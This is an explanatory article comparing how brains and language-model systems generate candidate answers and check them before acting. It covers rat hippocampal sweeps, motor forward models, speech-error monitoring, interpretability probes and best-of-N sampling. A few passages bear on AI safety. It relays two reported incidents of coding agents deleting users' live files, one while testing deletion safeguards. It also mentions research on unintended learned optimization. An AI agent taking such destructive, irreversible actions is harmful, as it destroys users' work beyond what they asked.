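# Generating candidate answers and checking them before responding, in brains and language models

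## What it means to try out an answer before giving it

A person, an animal or a computer program can respond to a situation in two ways. One is to give the response that past learning has tied to that kind of situation. The other is to come up with several possible responses, work out what each would lead to, and give the one with the best result. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that brains rehearse actions in this second way, using small-scale models of the world. Engineers have long built the same procedure into chess programs and robots, and now build it into software that runs on language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. It is harder to establish whether a language model ever does this without such help, because a good answer looks the same either way.

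The procedure is a loop with four parts. A generator proposes candidates, which are possible answers or actions that the system has not yet given or taken. A simulator, which neuroscientists call a forward model, predicts what each candidate would lead to. A verifier scores each candidate, or its predicted result, against an objective, which is the standard that a good response has to meet. The system then uses the scores to choose its output, so different scores could have produced a different output. An action needs a simulator because whether it is good or bad depends on its consequences. The simulator has little to do when the answer itself is what matters, as with a sum or a proof, because the verifier can score the answer directly.

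### Freeing disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent, here a language model that can run commands on a computer, to free 20 gigabytes of disk space. The agent might respond with any of three commands, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely one empties a temporary folder where an open program keeps the user's unsaved work. A direct policy is a learned mapping from situation to response that compares no alternatives when it responds. An agent that uses one will destroy the work every time if it always gives its most likely response, and half the time if it draws at random from its probabilities.

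The loop uses the same three commands as candidates. The simulator predicts the result of each, and the verifier scores that result using the objective. In this example, the objective gives one point per gigabyte freed, up to the 20 requested, and subtracts 100 points for any loss the user cannot undo.

| Candidate command | Proposal probability | Predicted result | Score | Probability after scoring |
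|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the temporary folder | 0.5 | Frees 30 GB, destroys unsaved work | −80 | below 0.001 |
| Empty the cache of downloaded packages | 0.3 | Frees 25 GB, all of it available to download again | 20 | 0.87 |
| Compress old log files | 0.2 | Frees 5 GB, loses nothing | 5 | 0.13 |

The simplest way to use the scores is to run the highest-scoring candidate, here the package cache. A softer rule, which keeps some of the generator's preference, multiplies each proposal probability by e^(s/10), where s is the score, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The last column shows the resulting probabilities.

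A failure in any part can spoil the result. If the simulator misses the unsaved work, the temporary folder scores 20, the same as the cache. The softer rule then raises the folder's probability from 0.5 to 0.59, so the agent is more likely to delete that work with the loop than without it. The same happens if the verifier counts only gigabytes. If the generator proposes only the temporary folder, the agent's best option is to do nothing, even with perfect predictions and scores. And if the scores never reach the step that runs the command, the agent deletes the files despite having checked.

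Two accidents with coding agents come close to this, though each rests on a single developer's account. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a since-deleted Reddit post about an agent that cleared out a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files elsewhere. The agent wrongly predicted the effect of the clean-up because it treated the junctions as ordinary folders, and it removed 48,218 live files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test that correctly flagged the user's home directory as a dangerous target for deletion. The test's own clean-up step, which reused the same variable name, then deleted the directory anyway.

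### The same answer without a comparison

The direct policy and the loop can arrive at the same command. If training had shown the agent thousands of sessions in which clearing the package cache was the right step, a direct policy would give that command at once. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks of up to 270 million parameters on 10 million games annotated by Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations. The resulting player runs no explicit search, yet it reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Some versions learned to copy moves and others to put a value on each move, so some may still rank moves, but the search through continuations took place earlier, in Stockfish. The network approximates the results of that search.

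In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer already did the searching. The distinction matters to them because training might produce a network that runs an unintended search of its own.

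*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes an intermediate case, successor representations. This reinforcement learning technique stores predictions about which states a system will later visit, so the system can choose flexibly without simulating every path at the time of the choice.

Changing the facts helps to tell the possibilities apart. If someone moves the unsaved work into the package cache, a working loop should change both its prediction and its choice, while a direct policy will change its choice only if training taught it to respond to that cue. Broad training can teach many such cues, so behaviour alone can narrow the possibilities but can't establish which one is correct.

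### When checking is easier than producing

Generating and checking candidate answers takes more work than responding directly. The extra work is worthwhile only if the verifier uses something that the generator did not. Often it can, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking the proposed answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that for some generation tasks, a program can check a finished string in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length), but producing a valid string is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for NP-hard problems.

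For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. Human annotators marked both the steps and the judgments. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. A model that approved every step would have scored exactly the share of correct steps, so scoring higher requires some ability to tell right steps from wrong ones, at least where most steps are right. Researchers call the gain from filtering a model's outputs by its own judgments the generation-verification gap, although *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists several distinct phenomena that go by that name.

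For other tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a dartboard. A bigger board is easier to hit, but saying exactly where its edge runs can still be hard. Similarly, a generator needs only one of many acceptable answers, while a verifier has to separate borderline successes from failures. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no program can decide for every other program whether it halts. The disk-space agent faces a mild version of this problem. There are many harmless ways to free space, but to certify that a long clean-up script loses nothing, the verifier must account for every file the script touches. It can reject whatever it cannot check, but it will then reject some good commands too.

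### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers the layers compute are called activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write h(ℓ, i) for the activations after layer ℓ at position i. We can therefore picture the activations as a grid, with layers in one direction and text positions in the other.

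Each forward pass of the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Later passes therefore process the text the model has already generated.

The probability of a whole command is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. The 0.5 for the temporary folder need not appear anywhere in the network as a single number. A probability of 0.3 for the package cache means that the model would write that command in about three runs out of ten, and this can be true even if nothing in the network compares the two commands.

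Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. The model generates the trace one token at a time, like any other output, and the forward passes that produce the final answer have the trace in their input.

### Around the model, in its trace or in its activations

This way of producing text leaves three places for a loop. The most visible is around the model, where other software draws candidates from it, obtains predictions, scores them and acts on the scores. Many agents have no such loop. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as largely reactive, going from the current observation to the next action. The remedy it surveys is a text world model, a simulator that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a written prediction, such as the output a terminal would show.

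*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) writes the loop out as a prompt. The prompt lists candidate actions, each with a forecast and a numerical weight, and the model chooses one or composes a new action if none will do. The parts of the loop can also come from different networks. In the robot experiments of *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a learned policy proposes actions and a world model selects which to execute. The planner had to score hundreds of candidates at every control step without the policy's proposals, but with them, success on seven tasks stopped improving beyond sixteen candidates.

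A model that can test actions before taking them won't necessarily do so, or use the results well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models decide at each step whether to take an action for real or try it in a simulator. The simulator's prediction was then added to the text the model reads. For the interactive tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. But most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and the models misused its predictions about 15% of the time. GPT-5 has since had several successors, so these rates may have changed.

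A loop can also run in the reasoning trace, where the model writes a candidate, what would follow from it, and then a verdict. Because each token returns as input, the verdict can affect what comes next, but it may not. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) checks this by classifying whether an agent's final action carries out the candidate its written reasoning finally settled on, an earlier one, or none of them. Its instructions give the example of an agent that decides in its reasoning to search the countertop for a bar of soap before the sink, but then goes to the sink.

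The remaining place where a model could generate and check candidates is within its activations, without ever writing them as text. A single forward pass allows only as many successive steps as the network has layers, but attention lets later positions use what earlier ones computed, so a hidden computation could extend over many tokens. Finding such a loop requires tools that examine the activations, because the output doesn't show it.

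### Reading activations and changing them

The most common of these tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that this kind of work, mostly from 2016 to 2019, produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but urges care about what its presence implies. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but does not show whether the network uses that property.

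A small network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output gives weight 1 to the middle value and weight 0 to the other two. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers the sum of i and j without error. But changing that value from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, because the output doesn't depend on it.

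Replacing the 5 was a causal intervention, in which researchers change chosen activations or components and observe whether the output changes. They can set activations to zero, amplify them, or patch in activations from a run on a different input. When Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from all three families they studied, but patching the activations there redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) add in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that some future tokens are easy to decode even without planning. For example, a probe could predict many tokens ahead in a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

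*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two weaknesses of interventions. An attempt to remove a property may leave traces that the network can still recover, and it may damage other properties that accompany the target, so researchers may attribute the change in the output to the wrong property. Failing to find something also doesn't prove that it is absent. Sion trained a probe to identify the path that a model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds. The probe was right on 2.0% of paired cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that saw only the text and the choice. This result counts against this probe in those worlds, but a more sensitive method might still find something.

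Even sound evidence usually concerns only one part of the loop. Sion distinguishes information about possible futures, the processing that constructs it, and its influence on the choice, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose a probe on the disk-space agent detects the prediction "unsaved work will be lost" before the agent has written a command. This shows that the prediction is present. If erasing it makes the agent run the destructive command more often, the network uses it. Neither finding shows that the network considered the package cache as an alternative or scored both commands against one standard, since a learned aversion to anything near unsaved work would produce both results. If the network does compare the commands, swapping their predicted results should swap the choice. Changing the objective inside the network so that only gigabytes count should also make the command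 for the temporary folder the most likely one again.

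## How brains are thought to test actions and words in advance

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik described reasoning as three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, derives new symbols from them, and translates the result back into something to do or look for. An engineer does this on paper when calculating whether a bridge will hold before anyone builds it. Craik suggested that the nervous system works the same way, using a small-scale model of the world and of the organism's own possible actions. This would let the organism react to situations before they arise.

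Craik used "model" to mean a physical system whose parts relate to each other as the parts of the real process do. It need not look like the thing it models. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to trace the height of the tide at a given port. Craik had no recordings of brain activity to support the idea. Researchers have since looked for such models in navigation, movement and speech, and in each case have recorded some parts of the loop and inferred the others.

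### Rats at a fork in a maze

A rat that reaches a fork in a maze often stops and turns its head towards one path and then the other before moving on. The psychologist Karl Muenzinger named this behaviour vicarious trial and error (VTE) in the 1930s, and Edward Tolman argued that the rat was sampling the outcome of each option without walking to it. *The hippocampus and exploration* summarises three phases that Tolman described. Rats first choose at random and show no VTE, then show a lot of it while their choices improve, and stop showing it once they have mastered the task. Deliberation that gives way to habit would produce this pattern, but we can't tell from head movements alone whether the rat is doing more than looking.

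Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation, gave the idea firmer support. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Once researchers have mapped where each cell fires, they can estimate a rat's location from the cells firing at a given moment. The estimate usually matches the rat's actual position.

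Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, reported that the location decoded from a rat's brain activity sometimes differs from its actual location. They recorded from CA3, a region of the hippocampus, while rats ran two kinds of maze, which Johnson (2008) describes in *On the use of cognitive maps*. Six rats learned a maze with four forks in a row, and two learned one with a single fork, where a tone signalled which side held food. As a rat made its decision, the decoded location moved ahead of its body, first down one path and then down the other. These sweeps ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, and they accompanied vicarious trial and error (VTE), in which a rat pauses and looks back and forth between paths. Johnson also found that many of the spikes that place cells fired outside their usual areas, which had looked like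 noise, together formed a coherent representation of another location.

A sweep down the left path runs through places the rat would pass if it turned left, so it resembles a candidate action together with its predicted result. The recordings do not show the rat scoring that result. *From Focused Thought to Reveries*, which describes a memory system for a robot, shows how scoring could be added. The simulated animal's memory replays places A, B and C when it looks left, and X, Y, Z and the goal when it looks right, so it goes right. The sweeps in CA3 do not show that rats also use predicted results to choose a path.

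Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found a faster and more regular pattern. They recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats that had to choose between the left and right arms of a maze without any external cue. As a rat approached the fork, firing could alternate between cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm, with one arm represented in each cycle of the theta rhythm, an oscillation of about eight cycles per second that is present while a rat moves. Early firing within a cycle tended to represent the rat's current position, and firing in the second half represented a place it might reach, in either the arm it went on to choose or the one it rejected.

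Alternation could arise by chance, so Kay and colleagues shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times. About 34 of the shuffles contained as much alternation as the real data. They also tested 141 individual stretches of alternation, and 93 passed a similar test. The pattern often appeared while rats were running at speed without turning their heads, so it does not require VTE.

The hippocampus represented two candidates in quick succession, but this alternating activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take. This may be because the rats were still learning the task, or because the comparison takes place elsewhere in the brain. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* decoded slower activity, which unfolds over a whole run through the maze, in the prefrontal cortex and in CA1, another region of the hippocampus. In both places, this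 activity predicted the rat's choice well above chance, even on the stem that both routes share. It could be part of making the decision, or it could reflect a decision that the rat has already made.

Flexible navigation doesn't prove that an animal tests actions in advance. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, points out that an animal can have a map of its surroundings and never use it to play out actions. It might instead learn which target to head for next from each location, and it would still find its way after a current pushed it off course. Bennett makes a similar point about animals that stop working for a food once they have eaten their fill of it. They seem to predict the outcome, but if hunger is one of the cues they have learned to respond to, they need no prediction.

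### What damage and old age do to the behaviour

If VTE is the outward sign of a search in the hippocampus, damage to the hippocampus should reduce VTE. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) tested this in rats on a maze with two successive forks and four goal boxes. The rats had to find which box held food, and the food then stayed there for nine more trials before moving. Six rats had lesions that destroyed an average of about 60% of the cells in the hippocampus, and five had a sham operation.

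The rats with hippocampal lesions chose less accurately than the intact rats, both before and after they had found the food, but made about as many VTE movements per trial. Intact rats made more of these movements while they did not know where the food was, then ran straight to it once they did. The lesioned rats showed no significant change. Because the groups had only five and six animals, and the change was tested separately in each, this is modest evidence that the hippocampus links the behaviour to uncertainty. The results are better evidence that rats can make the movements when much of their hippocampus is gone. In a second task, where the rats had to pick a doorway by the colour of its curtain, the lesions affected neither accuracy nor VTE.

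Old rats can show more vicarious trial and error (VTE) than younger ones without making better choices. *Aging impairs deliberation and behavioral flexibility in inter-temporal choice* (Breton, Seeland and Redish, 2015) describes an experiment in which rats chose between one food pellet after a second and up to four pellets after a longer delay. Choosing the delayed side lengthened its delay by a second and choosing the other side shortened it by a second, so alternating kept the delay constant and repeating a choice changed it. Late in a session, rats aged five and nine months showed more VTE on the laps that changed the delay, when thinking ahead would have been useful. Rats older than 27 months showed more VTE overall, but it did not depend on what they were doing, and they settled on delays similar to those of the younger rats.

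Breton and colleagues did not record from the hippocampus in this experiment, so the old rats may have lost the sweeps, or they may have had sweeps that no longer influenced their choices. Either way, VTE alone is a poor measure of deliberation. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* describes VTE as "related to, but not necessarily identical to" deliberation.

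### The simulation-selection model

The recordings don't show how a rat would choose among possible routes. In *Remembering rewarding futures*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed that it does so using two neighbouring regions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. In their simulation-selection model, CA3 produces sequences of places, including routes the animal has never taken. CA1 receives CA3's output, then strengthens and passes on the sequences that lead to reward. CA3 would therefore act as both generator and simulator, and CA1 would act as the verifier.

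The proposal is based on differences between CA3 and CA1 cells in the hippocampus. CA3 cells connect to one another through many weak synapses, so activity can spread from one place cell to the next in many different orders. CA1 cells lack these connections, but their firing depends strongly on reward.

Suppose that CA1 cells fire more the closer the rat is to food. While the rat explores, CA3 and CA1 cells that cover the same spot will fire together most often near the food, so the synapses between them will grow strongest there. When the rat later rests, CA3 runs through sequences of places. CA1 repeats sequences that end at the food, because they cross strong synapses, and mostly doesn't repeat those that lead nowhere useful. Jung and colleagues give the example of a rat that has always walked around a barrier to reach its food. CA3 could produce the direct route that the barrier blocks,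 and CA1 would strengthen it because it ends at food. If someone then removes the barrier, the rat is likely to take the shortcut.

Most of this selection would happen before the rat faces the choice. CA3 can produce new sequences most freely during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity that occur in rest and deep sleep. These sequences are also very fast. In one example from Johnson's thesis, activity traced an entire maze in 220 milliseconds while the rat sat at a feeder, although running that maze took 10 to 12 seconds. A rat at a fork would then draw on routes ranked during earlier rehearsal, much as the chess network described above relies on search that Stockfish did in advance.

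Several experiments fit the model in which CA1 selects from options that CA3 supplies. Signals related to reward value are stronger in CA1 than in CA3, and the routes that CA1 replays tend to lead towards food, including food that the rat has seen but never reached. In mice, silencing CA1 impaired learning which side was more rewarding, but the animals could still choose using values they had already learned. This fits the idea that CA1 ranks options between choices and counts against the idea that it evaluates them at the moment of choosing. Silencing CA3 did not impair value learning, which is harder to reconcile with the model, though mice have little need for new routes in a maze with two familiar goals.

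A sleep experiment that Jung and colleagues cite comes closest to causal evidence. Experimenters stimulated a reward pathway in an animal's brain whenever a particular place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animal spent more time in the place that the cell represented. Attaching reward to a place during sleep can therefore change what an animal does later. But the experimenters supplied the reward, whereas in the model, CA1 does this. Jung and colleagues call their proposal speculative. One of its predictions, that replays in CA3 depend less on value than replays in CA1, still needed testing when they published.

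Breton and colleagues describe a different hypothesis, in which the prefrontal cortex acts as the generator by sending plans to the hippocampus when the rat is uncertain, and the hippocampus simulates their outcomes. In *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* (2022), Stout, Hallock and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that VTE requires the two areas to work together.

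### Predicting the result of a movement

Research on movement offers the most exact account of how a brain could predict the results of its own actions. Signals from the eyes and limbs take around a tenth of a second or more to reach the brain and affect movement, so a person who relied on them alone would always be correcting an arm position that was already out of date. A forward model avoids this delay by predicting how the body will move and what sensory signals will result. It bases the prediction on an efference copy, which is a copy of the command the brain sends to the muscles. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* (Miłkowski, 2015) traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century work on eye movements.

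The brain can then compare the prediction with the sensation that arrives. In a common mathematical version, the updated estimate is

estimate = prediction + K × (sensation − prediction),

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the senses are more reliable. If the forward model predicts that the hand has moved 30 centimetres, the senses report 32, and K is 0.25, the estimate is 30.5 centimetres. The difference of 2 centimetres also serves as an error signal for improving the forward model.

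In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt showed what happens when the comparison goes wrong. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and fixed it in place, which reversed the direction of visual motion. When the fly turned, it saw movement opposite to what its command should have produced. Its corrections increased the mismatch, so it kept circling.

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, asked people to move one hand in the dark and then indicate where it was. People overestimated how far they had moved. The error grew to about 0.9 centimetres after one second of movement and then slowly shrank. A simulation that relied on a slightly inaccurate forward model at first, and increasingly on the senses afterwards, produced the same pattern. The forward model is inferred from how well the simulation fits the recorded errors.

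Later experiments tested the idea more directly. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli*, had people stroke their own palm using a robot. The strokes felt more ticklish as the robot's delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds, as expected if an accurate, well-timed prediction normally dulls the sensation. Chris Miall, Wolpert and colleagues had suggested in 1993 that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, makes such predictions. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disrupting State Estimation in the Human Cerebellum*, briefly disturbed it with magnetic pulses just before people reached for a target. Their reaches missed as if the brain had planned them from where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier. Because disturbing the cerebellum changed how people moved, the result supports the view that the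 brain uses the prediction as well as making it.

All of these experiments concern a command that the brain has already issued. The forward model estimates where the hand is, and none of the experiments requires a second candidate movement. *Multiple Paired Forward and Inverse Models for Motor Control* (Wolpert and Kawato, 1998) describes a system with several forward models running at once. Suppose a person lifts a carton that may be full or empty. One model predicts the lift for a full carton and another for an empty one. Each model's influence over the movement is proportional to e^(−error²/2σ²), where error is the model's prediction error and σ sets how much error the system tolerates. With errors of 1 and 3 centimetres and σ at 2, the more accurate model gets 73% of the control. The system selects the best description of the carton, but it does not rank possible actions by how good their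 results would be.

To test an action in advance, the brain would have to run the forward model while holding back the movement. The philosopher Rick Grush argued in *The Emulation Theory of Representation* (2004) that people do this when they imagine moving. Consistent with this, Decety, Jeannerod and Prablanc found in *The Timing of Mentally Represented Actions* (1989) that people take about as long to imagine walking to a target as to walk there. When participants carried a heavy load, however, their imagined walks took longer but their real ones did not. Imagining an action may use the same machinery as performing it, but the resulting prediction can be wrong.

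### Slips that speakers don't make

Researchers can use speech to study candidates that a person never utters. *Output Editing for Lexical Status in Artificially Elicited Slips of the Tongue* (Baars, Motley and MacKay, 1975) describes a way to cause slips in the laboratory. Participants read pairs of words silently and, at a signal, said the latest pair aloud. Several pairs in a row had the same initial sounds in the same order, such as "ball doze" and "bash door". The next pair reversed those sounds, as in "darn bore", and participants sometimes said "barn door" instead.

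Speakers swapped the first sounds of two words more often when the result was a pair of real words. "Darn bore", which becomes "barn door", led to more slips than "dart board", which becomes "bart doard". Baars, Motley and MacKay concluded that speakers check a phrase before saying it and stop most slips that would produce nonwords. In a further experiment, the target pairs were nonsense. Slips that formed real words were again more common when real words appeared elsewhere in the list, but not when the whole list was nonsense, as if speakers had stopped checking for real words.

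Motley, Camden and Baars (1982), in *Covert Formulation and Editing of Anomalies in Speech Production*, replaced the non-words with taboo words. In a pair such as "tool kits", swapping the first sounds gives a vulgar phrase. Participants made fewer of these slips than harmless ones. The experimenters also measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. It rose more for the taboo pairs even when participants said them correctly, apparently because they had reacted to the vulgar phrase without saying it.

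The preference for real words can also be explained without an editor. In Gary Dell's model, from *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Retrieval in Sentence Production* (1986), units for words and units for their sounds excite each other. If the sounds of "barn" become active by mistake, they activate the word "barn", which sends activation back to them. "Doard" has no word unit, so its sounds get no added activation. Slips that form words are therefore more common, even though nothing inspects them. Dell found that the preference vanished when participants had to respond within about half a second, as expected if activation needs time to travel back and forth. But an editor would need time too, so the result fits both explanations.

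The results from the nonsense lists are harder to explain by feedback alone, because the connections between words and sounds should stay the same whatever else is on the list. Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen repeated the experiment with better controls in *The Lexical Bias Effect Is Modulated by Context, but the Standard Monitoring Account Doesn't Fly* (2005). Context did matter, but not in the way the original account implied. In a list of nonsense, speakers seemed to suppress slips that formed real words. The researchers concluded that feedback and monitoring both operate, and that the monitor adjusts its standard to the situation.

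Taboo slips are also hard to explain by feedback alone. Feedback should make them more likely, because taboo words are real words, so something else must hold them back. Severens, Kühn and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Mechanisms Involved in the Internal Inhibition of Taboo Words*, scanned people's brains during a version of the task. When participants avoided a taboo slip, they showed more activity in a region of the right frontal lobe that is also active when people stop a movement on command. But the inhibition could act on a single word as it starts to become active, and this partial activation might also be enough to raise skin conductance. The experiments are good evidence that people react to some words before saying them, but weaker evidence that they assemble a whole phrase, evaluate it and then reject it.

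### What a speech monitor might compare

Theories of how speakers catch their own errors differ over what speakers check and what they check it against. In *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech* (1983), Willem Levelt proposed that people listen to themselves with the same system that they use to understand others. This system receives their voice through the ears, and their inner speech before they say it aloud. Checking inner speech would explain why a speaker who has begun to say "vertical" can break off after a single sound, as in "v- horizontal". A speaker who had to hear the "v" before recognising the mistake would stop later.

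If people notice their own speech errors by using the same system they use to understand others, those who understand speech poorly should also be poor at noticing their errors. But some people with aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage, understand others well and miss their own mistakes, while others understand poorly and still catch them. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011), in *Is Comprehension Necessary for Error Detection?*, proposed that the brain instead detects errors through conflict within speech production itself. Conflict is low when one word is far more active than its competitors and high when two are almost equally active, which makes an error more likely. Among the patients they studied, the ability to detect errors correlated with measures of word production but not significantly with measures of comprehension.

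A conflict monitor detects competition between possible words without a simulator or any information about what the words mean. This takes little computation but limits the problems it can catch. It could detect that "vertical" and "horizontal" are competing, but it would miss a rude remark that the speaker had chosen without hesitation, because nothing was competing with that remark.

*An Integrated Theory of Language Production and Comprehension* (Pickering and Garrod, 2013) applies forward models to language. When a speaker decides what to say, a copy of that decision, called an efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts the meaning, grammar and sound of the coming words before the speaker has fully prepared them. The speaker then compares the prediction with the words as they take shape. If someone intends to say "left" but starts to say "right", the sounds won't match the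 prediction. The comparison won't detect a mistake in the decision itself, because the prediction is based on that decision.

Recordings of the brain's response to a speaker's own voice support part of this account. The auditory cortex responds less when people hear themselves speak than when they hear a recording of the same speech. In *What Does Motor Efference Copy Represent?*, Niziolek, Nagarajan and Houde (2013) found that this reduction was smaller for vowels that strayed from the speaker's usual pronunciation, and that speakers tended to correct those vowels while still saying them. This shows that the brain compares a predicted sound with the actual one. The theory also requires the brain to predict meaning and grammar and compare those predictions with words not yet spoken, which the study did not test. In *The Poor Helping the Rich*, a reply to Pickering and Garrod, Strijkers, Runnqvist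 and colleagues asked how a rough prediction could check something more complete than itself.

### Two accounts of the whole loop

Most of this work deals with one or two parts of the loop. In *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, Herd, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) tried to combine all of them in a neural network simulation, the proposer-predictor-actor-critic model. In this model, task-relevant areas of the cortex quickly propose one plan based on past learning. Other areas of the cortex and the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, can then predict its outcome. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, accept or reject the plan according to how well similar plans have turned out in similar situations. If they reject it, the cortex proposes another. The critic compares the eventual result with what the brain expected, and the difference controls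 dopamine release, which trains both the cortex and the basal ganglia.

The model evaluates plans one at a time, so their order matters. In the disk-space example, suppose it accepts any plan that scores above zero. If it evaluates compressing the log files first, it will accept that plan, which scores 5, and never reach the package cache plan, which scores 20. A higher threshold would avoid this mistake but would take more rounds. The prediction step is optional. Skipping it makes decisions faster but reduces accuracy and the ability to handle new situations.

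Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a different account in his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In this account, a Thought Generator, located mainly in the cortex, produces thoughts one at a time. A thought may include both a plan and its expected results, so there is no separate simulator. A set of Thought Assessors then predicts how the thought bears on matters such as food, pain or stress. The Steering Subsystem, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, combines these predictions into an overall judgment. If the judgment is favourable, the thought persists and any action in it goes ahead; otherwise, the brain drops the thought and the generator produces another.

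In this account, the verifier has a learned part, the assessors, and an innate part, the Steering Subsystem. The assessors learn from what happens after a thought. If a person thinks about a certain food and then eats it, the assessor that predicts salivation adjusts to match the body's actual response. The Steering Subsystem cannot interpret the thought itself and receives only the assessors' predictions, so inaccurate predictions can make a bad plan look good even when the innate judgment is sound.

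Both accounts draw on established findings, such as recordings in which dopamine cells respond to the difference between expected and actual reward. But the division into proposer and predictor, or into generator and assessors, is theory, and a direct policy trained by the same dopamine signal would also fit those recordings. Lesions offer a more specific test of Herd and O'Reilly's version. If prediction is optional and depends partly on the hippocampus, damage there should impair choices that require working out consequences, but not those that past learning can handle. The rats Bett and colleagues studied fit this prediction, since they did worse at finding food in the maze but no worse at choosing a curtain by its colour. However, the same result would follow if the hippocampus merely stored which box had held the food, so the experiment can't show whether the damage impaired prediction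 or memory.

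## Sampling several answers and choosing with a separate verifier

The simulated brain in Herd and O'Reilly's model considers one plan at a time and accepts the first one that passes its check. Software built around a language model can instead collect several answers before choosing one. Engineers can also measure each part of the process because they built it.

The standard method is best-of-N sampling. The designer first sets the objective, such as writing a program that does what the user asked. The software then runs the language model N times on the same question, drawing each token from the model's probabilities so that the answers differ. A verifier that took no part in writing the answers scores each one. The software returns the highest-scoring answer, or abstains if none reaches a set threshold. A common variant, resampling, draws answers one by one and returns the first that the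 verifier accepts.

The method works only if the batch contains a right answer and the verifier can find it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call these two requirements coverage and precision. If each answer to a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all N answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage for that question, the probability that at least one answer is right, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.2, ten answers include a right one with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89.

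Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts helped greatly where software could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in public software projects, one model fixed 15.9% of the faults with a single attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system of the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Extra attempts helped much less on mathematics problems without an automatic check. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of these problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000, but methods that had to pick an answer without knowing the solution improved at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. Most of the right answers were probably not lucky guesses, since the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to a set of easier problems and found over 90% of it sound.

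### Tests, proof checkers, trained scorers and votes

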